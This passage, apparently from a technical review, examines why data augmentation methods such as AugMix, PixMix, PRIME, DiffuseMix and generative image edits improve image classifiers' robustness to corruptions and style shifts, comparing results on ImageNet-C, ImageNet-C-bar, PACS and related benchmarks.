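5. During training, show the classifier each real image together with one of its edits, picked at random.

Yuan and colleagues used four datasets that sort images into domains. PACS has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home has art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photos. NICO++ has photos from different settings, such as autumn, water and dim light. DomainNet covers 345 classes in six styles. They trained a ResNet-50 on one domain at a time, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested it on the other domains. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

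| Training | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| AugMix | 64.6 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 26.2 |
| PixMix | 67.1 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 25.5 |
| Edited images | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 |
| Images generated from text alone | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Images retrieved from the web | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

Editing beats AugMix and PixMix on all four datasets. The gains are largest where the style changes and small on NICO++, where every image is a photograph. More detailed prompts, written by a language model, raised the NICO++ result to 73.7%.

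Images generated from the prompt alone did even better, so keeping part of the original picture seems to have hurt more than it helped in these tests.

The advantage does not extend to low-level corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, training with edited images gave 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for ordinary training and 78.6% for PixMix. Stable Diffusion also failed on unfamiliar subjects. Its edits of tissue slides and cell images looked unrealistic, and its edits of wheat photographs often showed the wrong plant.

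### Blending edits back into the original

An edit can damage the object that the label refers to. Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseMix*, reduce this risk by keeping half of each original image:

1. Edit the image with a prompt that works like a photo filter, such as "snowy", "sunset" or "watercolor art".
2. Join one half of the edited image to the other half of the original.
3. Blend in a fractal at 20% strength.

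The experiments with ResNet-50 show why the second step matters. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 85.5% with ordinary training, 87.6% with edited images alone, 90.6% with half-and-half images, and 91.3% when fractals were also added. On a flower dataset, edited images alone lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 77.4%, while the full method raised it to 80.2%.

These are clean accuracies, and the main experiments include neither ImageNet-C nor a natural shift. One table in the paper is meant to show error rates under an adversarial attack, which changes each pixel slightly to increase the network's loss. However, it probably doesn't measure errors under attack, because its figures for ordinary training and Puzzle Mix exactly match their error rates on unaltered images, on both datasets tested. For CIFAR-100, the table lists an error of 17.4% for DiffuseMix and 23.7% for ordinary training.

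*InstructMixup* uses a simple detector to find the most eye-catching parts of an image and cuts out patches that contain enough of them. Before training starts, a generative model changes each patch's texture, lighting or style, and a pretrained classifier filters out edits that no longer match the label. The method then blends a fractal into the patch, rotates the eye-catching part by up to 30 degrees and blurs the rest. Finally, it enlarges the patches to full size and blends their average with the original image. Training randomly alternates between this procedure and three simpler ones, including Mixup and CutMix.

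With ResNet-50, this lowered the error under Gaussian noise from 29.1% to 23.6%, and under random replacement from 41.7% to 37.7%. The paper labels these results ImageNet-C, but random replacement is not one of that benchmark's corruptions. The noise must also be much milder than ImageNet-C's, because an ordinary ResNet-50 averages about 61% error on that benchmark.

The generative edits themselves seem to add very little. InstructMixup's predecessor, FracMix, uses no generative model and scores 23.9% and 37.9% on the same two tests. On clean images, InstructMixup beats FracMix by exactly 0.20 points in 18 of 20 comparisons and by 0.30 in the other two. Separately trained networks rarely give such uniform differences, so these small gains need replication. The paper does not test natural shifts.

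### Does the gain come from the generator's training data?

AugMix uses no sketches or cartoons, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on web images that include both. Yuan and colleagues also named the test styles in their prompts. To check how much this mattered, they repeated the PACS experiment without edits in the style being tested. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, still well above the 68.9% of the best conventional method.

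That average does not hold for classifiers trained on photographs, the usual case in practice. Their accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.5%, below the 58.4% of the best conventional method. Even the remaining gains may not come from diversity alone, because leaving a style out of the prompts doesn't remove it from the generator's training data.

A more direct test skips the generator and uses the same prompts to search the web collection for real images. The last row of the domain table gives the results. Retrieved images nearly matched images generated from text on PACS and beat them on Office-Home, so much of the benefit on those two datasets is available without generating anything. Retrieved images did slightly worse than generated ones on NICO++ and much worse on DomainNet.

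Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $T$ be the facts a classifier needs to learn, $D$ the generator's training data and $S$ the images it generates. If $S$ depends on $T$ only through $D$, then

$$I(T;S) \le I(T;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Generated images cannot contain more information about the task than the data behind them. They can still be more useful for training if they present that information in a more convenient form.

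Geng and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, on five classification tasks. For each task they used either synthetic images from Stable Diffusion or real images from LAION-2B, the generator's training set. With equal numbers of images, the real ones always did as well or better. On a dataset of aircraft models, accuracy was 64.9% without extra images, 68.7% with 139,000 synthetic ones and 82.7% with as many real ones. On ImageNet, synthetic images sometimes reduced accuracy while real ones improved it. The researchers attribute the difference partly to visual flaws such as blur and partly to wrong details in the objects. These tests measure ordinary accuracy, so they don't settle whether synthetic images improve accuracy on shifted images.

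Generation has a clearer advantage when useful combinations of attributes are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on faces in which gender and hair colour were correlated, then reversed the pairing in the test images. Accuracy dropped by 22.3 points with ordinary training, 20.7 with retrieved images and 8.8 with generated ones. A prompt can specify each combination directly, while a search depends on what the collection contains and how well the search engine finds it.

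A generator trained only on the classifier's own training images would best isolate the effect of diversity. The CIFAR experiments with stylized synthetic images come closest to this, although their style-transfer network was trained on ImageNet. There, adding synthetic images to style transfer and TrivialAugment gained 1.5 points on CIFAR-100-C.

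## Why would training on distorted images help with distortions never seen?

AugMix reduces errors under noise even though it adds no noise to its training images. Part of the reason may be that some augmented images happen to resemble the test corruptions, or that augmentation makes networks rely less on texture. Researchers have also proposed four more general explanations, which make different predictions:

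- **Frequency.** Augmentation changes how much a network relies on fine detail and how much on broad patterns. It should help with corruptions that damage what the network has learned to ignore, and may hurt with others.
- **Affinity and diversity.** Augmented images should be varied but still recognisable to an ordinary network. Methods that achieve both should work best.
- **Flat minima.** Training on images close to the originals leads to weights that tolerate small changes, which also makes the network tolerate changed inputs. Methods that produce many such images should help most.
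- **Inner layers.** A corruption disturbs a network's later layers more than its early ones. Making the early layers more stable should therefore improve robustness.

The best way to test a proposed cause is to change it directly and check whether robustness changes too. Researchers have done this for frequency and for inner layers. They have also varied diversity, but measured only accuracy on ordinary images. The evidence that augmentation works through flat minima is mostly correlational.

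### Frequency

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, called its Fourier components. Low-frequency components have broad stripes and describe gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, while high-frequency components have narrow stripes and describe edges and fine texture. For example, a row of four pixels with values 6, 2, 6, 2 is the sum of a constant 4 and an alternating pattern of +2, −2, +2, −2. A blur averages neighbouring pixels, which removes the alternating pattern and leaves the 4s.

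Natural images are strongest at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the image it is strongest at high frequencies. Blur also affects mainly high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes affect mainly low ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, showed that networks can classify images using only low or only high frequencies. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies, which left images that looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50% with only high frequencies, which people could hardly see.

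They then compared several ways of training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Two of the networks had a filter in front that removed either high or low frequencies from every image. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian noise in training | 93.7 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
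| High frequencies removed | 92.4 | 74.5 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 69.2 |
| Low frequencies removed | 93.8 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 76.2 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy on shot noise and glass blur by more than 20 points, but reduced it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The frequency explanation predicts both changes if the network learns to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns.

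Filtering out frequencies tests this experimentally. Removing high frequencies had a similar effect to training with noise: it helped with noise and blur and hurt with fog and contrast. Removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on everything, but much more on noise and blur than on fog, except on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6%.

Another experiment counted against the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies, where natural images have little content, but need the low ones.

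AutoAugment, which varies its operations, mostly avoided the trade-off. With its brightness and contrast operations removed, it improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 86.1%. In the AugMix paper, with more operations removed and a different Wide ResNet, AutoAugment gained only three points.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the available corruptions except one, and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on the held-out corruption was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases. In a similar experiment, Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks failed on held-out noise. One possible reason for the difference is that when Yin and colleagues held out one kind of noise, their training images still included two others.

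#### AugMix's sensitivity map

A Fourier sensitivity map shows how easily each frequency disturbs a network. To make one, researchers add a single wave pattern to every test image and record the error rate, then repeat this for each of the other patterns. If $U_{i,j}$ is a pattern of size 1, an image $x$ becomes

$$x' = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ sets the strength of the pattern and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Networks trained with Gaussian noise had lower errors than the ordinary network at high frequencies and higher errors at the very lowest.

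Hendrycks and colleagues made such maps for CIFAR-10, adding each of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ patterns in turn to every test image. An ordinary Wide ResNet was robust at low frequencies, but its error rate exceeded 80% at high ones. Training with Cutout gave a similar map. The AugMix network was also robust at low frequencies and far more robust than the ordinary network at middle and high ones, so its map shows no sign of the trade-off that came with noise training.

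The map shows where AugMix helps, but it is only correlational evidence about why. AugMix changes many things about training at once, so the trained model's lower sensitivity to high frequencies could be a by-product of something else.

A more direct approach is to change a network's frequency sensitivity without augmentation. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured how strongly a network's output responds to small input changes at each frequency, and added a training penalty that shifts this response. The penalty improved accuracy on robustness tests, which suggests that frequency sensitivity affects robustness.

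### Affinity and diversity

Cutout and Mixup help even though their images are plainly unrealistic. Early users of augmentation assumed that it worked by producing realistic new examples, which does not explain this result. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) therefore measured two properties of augmentations separately in *Affinity and Diversity*.

Affinity is how well an ordinary network copes with the augmented images. If $A(m, D)$ is the accuracy of a network $m$ on a set of images $D$, then

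$$\text{affinity} = A(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - A(m, D_{\text{val}}),$$

where $m$ was trained without the augmentation, $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of held-out images and $D'_{\text{val}}$ contains their augmented versions. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, the affinity is −15 points. A value near zero means that the network finds the augmented images no harder than the originals.

An augmentation's diversity is the model's average loss on the augmented training images at the end of training. More varied images should be harder to fit, which keeps the loss higher.

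The researchers tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, mostly single operations at different settings. Neither measure predicted test accuracy well on its own. On CIFAR-10, for example, Cutout and 45-degree rotations of half the images both had an affinity below −15 points, yet raised accuracy by more than two points. The measures were more informative together. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity did consistently better, and among those with similar affinity, more diversity was generally better.

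A high score on this diversity measure can come from damaged images as well as varied ones. Blanking out every training image, for example, would keep the loss high without adding variety. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues make the same point about methods that try only to maximise the training loss.

*DivAug* (2021) uses a different measure, based on variance, and finds that accuracy gains generally increase with diversity and that diversity and affinity partly trade off. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024), several later studies agree that augmentations work best when both are high.

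Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also reduced diversity directly by augmenting each training image once, before training, and using that same version throughout, so the number of distinct images was the same as without augmentation. Almost every augmentation tested this way did worse than no augmentation, and every one did worse than when it was applied afresh each time. Modas and colleagues did find that a fixed set of PRIME images helped, but they added it to the originals, which increased the number of distinct images.

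Even a harmful augmentation can be useful for part of training. Flipping every CIFAR-10 image upside down throughout training reduced accuracy by almost 50%, but flipping them for only the first third of training led to slightly better final accuracy than not flipping them at all.

All these results are for accuracy on ordinary test images, which can improve without a gain in robustness, as it did with Cutout on CIFAR-10. AugMix's design fits the theory well, since its random operations add diversity and blending in the original image should keep affinity high. But these results do not yet establish that diversity and affinity predict performance on unseen corruptions.

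### Flat minima

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while at a sharp minimum they increase it quickly.

This matters for shifted images because changing the input can have the same effect on the output as changing the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 2, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. Raising either the input to 3.3 or the weight to 2.2 gives 6.6. If the loss stays small when the weight moves to 2.2, it also stays small when the input moves to 3.3.

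Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend this argument to deep networks. Their theorem about flatness compares all the weights that give zero loss, and proves that the sharpest minimum with augmentation is at least as flat as the sharpest one without it. The proof needs three conditions:

- The augmentation can produce every image within some distance $\gamma$ of the original.
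- The network responds almost linearly to small changes, and its derivatives have full rank, so that changes to the inputs or the weights can move the output in any direction.
- Training reaches zero loss on the augmented images.

The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not guarantee that training will find a flatter minimum. The first condition is also very demanding, and AugMix does not strictly meet it. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, but an AugMix image depends on at most 12 continuous random numbers (nine strengths and three blending weights), so these images cannot fill every direction around the original.

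A further theorem limits the error on shifted images. In simplified form, it states that

$$\text{error on shifted images} < \text{loss on augmented images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div} + C(\gamma).$$

The term $C(\gamma)$ shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider area around each image. Div measures how different the shifted images are from the originals, and augmentation does not change it. If corrupted images are easy to tell apart from clean ones, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}$ is close to 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

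#### Do the experiments fit the theory?

Yoo and Yoon compared five augmentations, including StyleAug, a form of random style transfer. The table gives their results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. In the table, sharpness is the average loss after small random changes to the weights, so a lower value means a flatter loss surface.

| Training | Augmented images very close to the original (%) | Sharpness | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
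|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 2.37 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 1.87 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 1.67 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 1.40 | 35.1 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 2.38 | 62.3 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 3.39 | 70.9 |

The three methods that produced a noticeable number of nearby images led to flatter minima and lower errors. The other two did not, but their networks were also much less accurate on clean images, which could explain their high errors regardless of flatness.

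Among the three successful methods, more nearby images did not mean a flatter minimum. AugMix produced the most but had the sharpest minimum, while PixMix had the flattest despite producing very few. However, PixMix's figure of 0.1% nearby images looks too low, since its published code leaves about 10% of images unchanged.

The ImageNet results are harder to reconcile with the theory. AugMix and DeepAugment produced almost the same share of nearby images, but DeepAugment lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 69.4% to 56.7%, while AugMix lowered it only to 69.3%. These figures come from a single run per method with the small ResNet-18, and most other studies did find a gain from AugMix. StyleAug had the highest accuracy of the five on PACS, which tests changes of style, even though it produced no nearby images on CIFAR-100 and almost none on ImageNet.

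Yoo and Yoon also combined DeepAugment with StyleAug, which gave an error of 53.5% on CIFAR-100-C, well below either method alone. They had expected little benefit, because both methods leave the area around the original empty. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment filled that area, but the error of 43.5% was no better than with AugMix alone.

Researchers can test whether flatness affects robustness by using training algorithms that search for flat minima directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation, for example, minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. Yoo and Yoon cite several studies in which such algorithms improved robustness. These results support a link between flatness and robustness, but they don't show that AugMix or PixMix works by making minima flatter.

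### Inner layers

*Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) looks at how corruptions affect the layers inside a network. For each feature, Yang and colleagues compared its value $z$ on a clean image $x$ with its value $\hat z$ on the corrupted image $\hat x$:

$$D = \frac{\|z - \hat z\|}{\|x - \hat x\|}.$$

A feature counts as robust if this ratio is below a chosen threshold. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones, and the pattern was similar across the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

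To test whether early features affect robustness, the researchers ranked the channels in the network's first stage by stability. They kept either the more stable or the less stable half, set the rest to zero, and retrained only a final linear layer on clean images. The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy was smaller with the more stable half for all 15 corruptions. Removing channels tests their effect directly, but the drop can also shrink because a network is less accurate on clean images.

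Their remedy changes the first-stage filters early in training:

1. Over five early epochs, compare the filters' outputs on clean and altered images, and remember the most stable set of filters.
2. Keep the more stable half of that set.
3. Replace the other half with copies of the stable filters, after shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing them.
4. Freeze these filters and train the rest of the network as usual.

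With ResNet-18, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.8%. In eight repeats with different random seeds, accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. Applying the remedy to deeper layers helped less, and at the deepest position it reduced accuracy to 30.6%. This fits the idea that early layers are the best place to apply it.

The remedy also works with augmentation, but the gains are uneven. These are the results of adding it to AugMix on ResNet-50:

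| Test | AugMix | AugMix with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 72.8 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet-3DCC, corruptions based on 3D scenes (mCE) | 70.3 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet-C-bar (mCE) | 74.8 | 75.4 |

The large gain on ImageNet-C may come partly from how the method chooses filters. The altered images in step 1 have added noise and changed contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. When the researchers used solarising instead, ResNet-18 gained 0.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 2.0 points with noise and contrast.

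These experiments are good evidence that stable early features help with corruptions, but weaker evidence about augmentation, because Yang and colleagues did not test whether AugMix's own gains come from more stable early features. The further improvement from their remedy suggests that AugMix leaves some of this instability.

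## Do the gains hold on corruptions unlike the augmentations?

An augmented image can look like a corrupted one even when different operations produced them. ImageNet-C's corruptions may therefore not be new to a network trained with augmentation, as the explanations so far have assumed they are. Mintun and colleagues measured this resemblance and found that it predicts the error on most corruptions. They also tested several methods on corruptions chosen to look different. AugMix kept about 60% of its gain over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of each image, kept about an eighth.

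### Blur from shifted copies

Mintun and colleagues first tested motion blur, which they left out of training. They trained a set of CIFAR-10 networks, each using a single type of augmentation operation. As in AugMix, they overlaid several randomly altered copies of each image. Networks trained with geometric operations, such as translation, still did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while colour operations gave no improvement.

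A thin bright line across a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 90, 0, 0 shows why. Averaging the row with one copy shifted a pixel to the left and another shifted a pixel to the right gives 0, 30, 30, 30, 0, which is exactly what a horizontal motion blur three pixels wide would produce.

### Minimal sample distance

To compare two transforms by appearance, Mintun and colleagues looked at how each one changes a network's internal features. They took a network trained with only the standard flips and crops and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its class scores. If $\hat f(x)$ is this list for an image $x$, the features of a transform $t$ are

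$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big],$$

the average change over a sample of images. The distance between two transforms is the ordinary straight-line distance between their features.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, so there is more than one way to define its distance from a corruption. One option is to average the features of all its transforms and measure from there. The minimal sample distance instead uses only the closest transform in a large random sample $\mathbb{A}$:

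$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $c$ runs over random instances of the corruption.

Suppose there are only two features, a corruption lies at (4, 0), and a scheme produces transforms at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The scheme's average is (0, 0), which is 4 away from the corruption, but its minimal sample distance is 1.

The nearest transform matters more because networks can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy images fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

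A broad augmentation scheme can therefore help with many corruptions, even if only a few of its images resemble each one. This also makes a good score harder to interpret, because a few chance resemblances may be enough to produce it.

### Does resemblance predict error?

Each subset of AugMix's nine operations makes a different augmentation scheme, for a total of $2^9 = 512$. Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with each scheme and compared its error on every CIFAR-10-C corruption with the scheme's minimal sample distance to that corruption. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when schemes closer to a corruption always have lower error on it.

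The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The researchers suggest that brightness varies too much between images for their features to represent it well. Fog had a correlation of 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but the distance did not predict how well AutoAugment performed on it.

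Some of this correlation could arise because a scheme with more operations is likely to come closer to every corruption and may also train a better network for other reasons. But individual operations affected specific corruptions. Solarising, which creates bright pixels, brought schemes closer to impulse noise and lowered the error on it, with little effect on motion blur. Horizontal translation did the same for motion blur, with little effect on impulse noise.

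Mintun and colleagues varied resemblance more directly. They drew 100,000 AugMix transforms, ranked them by closeness to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 1,000 randomly chosen transforms worked as well as drawing new ones throughout training. Around 100 of the closest transforms were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, though choosing close ones gained only about one point. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. This selection would be unfair in a benchmark comparison because it uses the test corruptions, but the results are good evidence that resemblance affects robustness, since all the transforms came from the same method.

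Modas and colleagues searched for the augmented images closest to those in ImageNet-C and found that blending itself made the matches closer. It reduced the average distance (in thousandths on their scale) from 20.6 to 17.5 for AugMix and from 10.6 to 7.7 for PRIME. AugMix's images resembled blur more than PRIME's did, and AugMix was also more accurate on motion and zoom blur.

### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

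If resemblance explains much of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this:

1. Adapt 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online. Give each one ten severities, all mild enough for people to recognise the picture.
2. Assemble 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions at five severities each. Accept a set only if an ordinary network's average error on it is within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
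3. Measure how far each new corruption is from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C.
4. Rank the corruptions by how much they add to the average distance of the sets that contain them, and keep the top ten.

Without the matched difficulty in step 2, the procedure would tend to select the most severe corruptions, because heavier distortion usually moves an image further in feature space. The researchers also fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they did not pick corruptions to make particular methods fail.

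The final ten are:

- five kinds of noise: blue, brown, Perlin, plasma and single-frequency;
- concentric sine waves;
- a checkerboard that hides parts of the image;
- sparkles and inverse sparkles;
- caustic refraction, which bends the image like rippling water.

A matching CIFAR-10-C-bar replaces some of these with other effects, such as lines, ripples and circular motion blur.

### How much of the gain remains?

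The table shows average error rates for ResNet-50, in percent. The last two columns give the reduction compared with ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
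| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method still beats ordinary training, but every gain shrinks. AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C and 4.2 points apart on ImageNet-C-bar. (The last three rows of results come from models that other groups released, with different training settings, so their gains are less exact.)

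The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. AugMix's gain falls from 15.9 points on CIFAR-10-C to 11.1 on CIFAR-10-C-bar, and Patch Gaussian's from 10.0 to 3.3.

ImageNet-C-bar is not generally harder than ImageNet-C for robust models. Mintun and colleagues tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data. Three had lower errors on ImageNet-C-bar, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, one did about the same on both, and a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram images did 1.1 points worse. General difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain why the augmentation methods consistently do worse on ImageNet-C-bar.

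Resemblance between augmentations and ImageNet-C corruptions may not explain every loss. On ImageNet-C-bar, Stylized ImageNet keeps only a third of its gain, although its repainted photographs don't obviously look like any ImageNet-C corruption. The researchers suggest that it helps mainly with high-frequency corruptions, and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of these.

The remaining gains are also uneven. These are the error rates on some of the ten corruptions:

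| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | Patch Gaussian | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 34.9 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 48.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 69.7 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 67.9 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 74.3 |

Blue noise alone accounts for almost half of AugMix's average gain. Its place in the set is doubtful because Mintun and colleagues concede that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise. They think their measure may not have detected this similarity because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, the average error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. The choice of corruptions can therefore determine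 whether a method appears to generalise.

### Patch Gaussian

Patch Gaussian lost more of its gain than any other method in the comparison. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to combine the benefits of Gaussian noise, which improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and Cutout, which does the opposite. The method adds noise of random strength to a square patch at a random position. A patch that covers the whole image amounts to ordinary noise training, while very strong noise in a small patch destroys the image content there, much like Cutout.

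This largely worked on CIFAR-10. A Wide ResNet's clean accuracy was 96.2% with ordinary training, 94.1% with noise over the whole image and 96.6% with Patch Gaussian. Patch Gaussian also had the lowest corruption error of the three.

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, or from 76.3 to 73.6 without the noise corruptions. Because the benchmark's files are JPEGs and compression changes the corruptions, Lopes and colleagues also applied 12 of the corruptions without the extra compression, setting the ordinary ResNet-50's score to 100. Patch Gaussian scored 87.2 on this test, but 96.9 when they left out noise, so most of its benefit was on noise.

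The Patch Gaussian paper chose the patch size and noise strength by testing on Gaussian noise, which it said would avoid overfitting to the benchmark, but Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian came close to all three noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so looks partly like noise. Because so much of its gain is tied to one kind of corruption, it does poorly on ImageNet-C-bar, as the resemblance theory would predict.

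### Do broader methods transfer better?

Mintun and colleagues expect broad schemes to transfer better because they have more chances to resemble a new corruption. They also found that adding dissimilar augmentations does little harm as long as some similar ones remain. PRIME, with its wide families of random distortions, is a good test. Modas and colleagues report these accuracies for ResNet-50, in percent:

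| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 48.3 |
| PRIME | 55.0 | 49.6 |

PRIME stays in first place, but its lead over AugMix falls from 6.7 points to 3.1. The drop is larger on ImageNet-100, from 10.9 points to 4.0. There, PRIME (59.2%) and DeepAugment (60.9%) were also less accurate on the checkerboard corruption than ordinary training (66.4%). PRIME's extra breadth helps on unfamiliar corruptions, but less than you would expect from its ImageNet-C score.

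PixMix, which blends fractals and feature visualisations into training images, has the strongest result. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered their ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%. Of the main methods they compared, Mixup came next at 55.0%, followed by AugMix without its consistency loss (56.5%), Stylized ImageNet (57.6%), AutoAugment (58.0%), CutMix (59.8%) and Cutout (60.2%).

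Their separate comparison of noise-like methods gives errors of 54.7% for images from EDSR, one of DeepAugment's two networks, and 57.7% for Noise2Net. Adversarial training was worse than ordinary training, at 64.9% or 68.0% depending on the type of attack. The comparison also shows no gain for ANT, but its listed error of 61.0% matches its ImageNet-R error in the same table. The speckle noise entry also matches its ImageNet-R error, so both may be copying mistakes. Mintun and colleagues did find a gain for ANT.

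### Do fractals resemble the new corruptions?

PixMix's success could mean that complex pictures teach a more general kind of robustness. It could also mean that they happen to look like ImageNet-C-bar. Plasma patterns are a familiar kind of random fractal, and visualisations of a network's early layers often consist of stripes and waves. The error rates from Hendrycks and colleagues make this suspicion reasonable:

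| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix, no consistency loss | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 86 | 83 | 48 |
| Single-frequency noise | 80 | 76 | 47 |
| Plasma noise | 77 | 71 | 48 |
| Blue noise | 62 | 51 | 40 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 75 | 65 |
| Brown noise | 45 | 42 | 34 |
| Checkerboard | 55 | 48 | 48 |
| Sparkles | 38 | 36 | 33 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 38 | 37 |
| Caustic refraction | 48 | 45 | 44 |

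The three corruptions that most resemble PixMix's mixing set, the two wave patterns and plasma noise, account for 60% of its total improvement. On the other seven, PixMix lowers the error by an average of 9.4 points and AugMix by 4.6, so PixMix is still well ahead, but by much less than on all ten.

The CIFAR results are consistent with this. CIFAR-10-C-bar contains no plasma noise or sine waves, and PixMix leads AugMix on it by only 2.8 points (13.6% error against 16.4%). This is almost the same as its lead on CIFAR-10-C and far below the 12.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. The datasets and networks also differ, so the comparison with ImageNet is only suggestive.

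Both parts of the mixing set work on their own. The error on ImageNet-C-bar was 47.4% with fractals alone and 45.3% with feature visualisations from a single type of network. So if the gains came from the mixed-in pictures resembling the corruptions, both kinds of picture would have to resemble them.

The obvious check is to compute the minimal sample distance from PixMix's images to each of the ten corruptions. The PixMix paper doesn't report it, and nobody else seems to have published it. A more decisive test would be to remove the striped and cloud-like pictures from the mixing set and retrain.

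### Corruptions that follow the scene's depth

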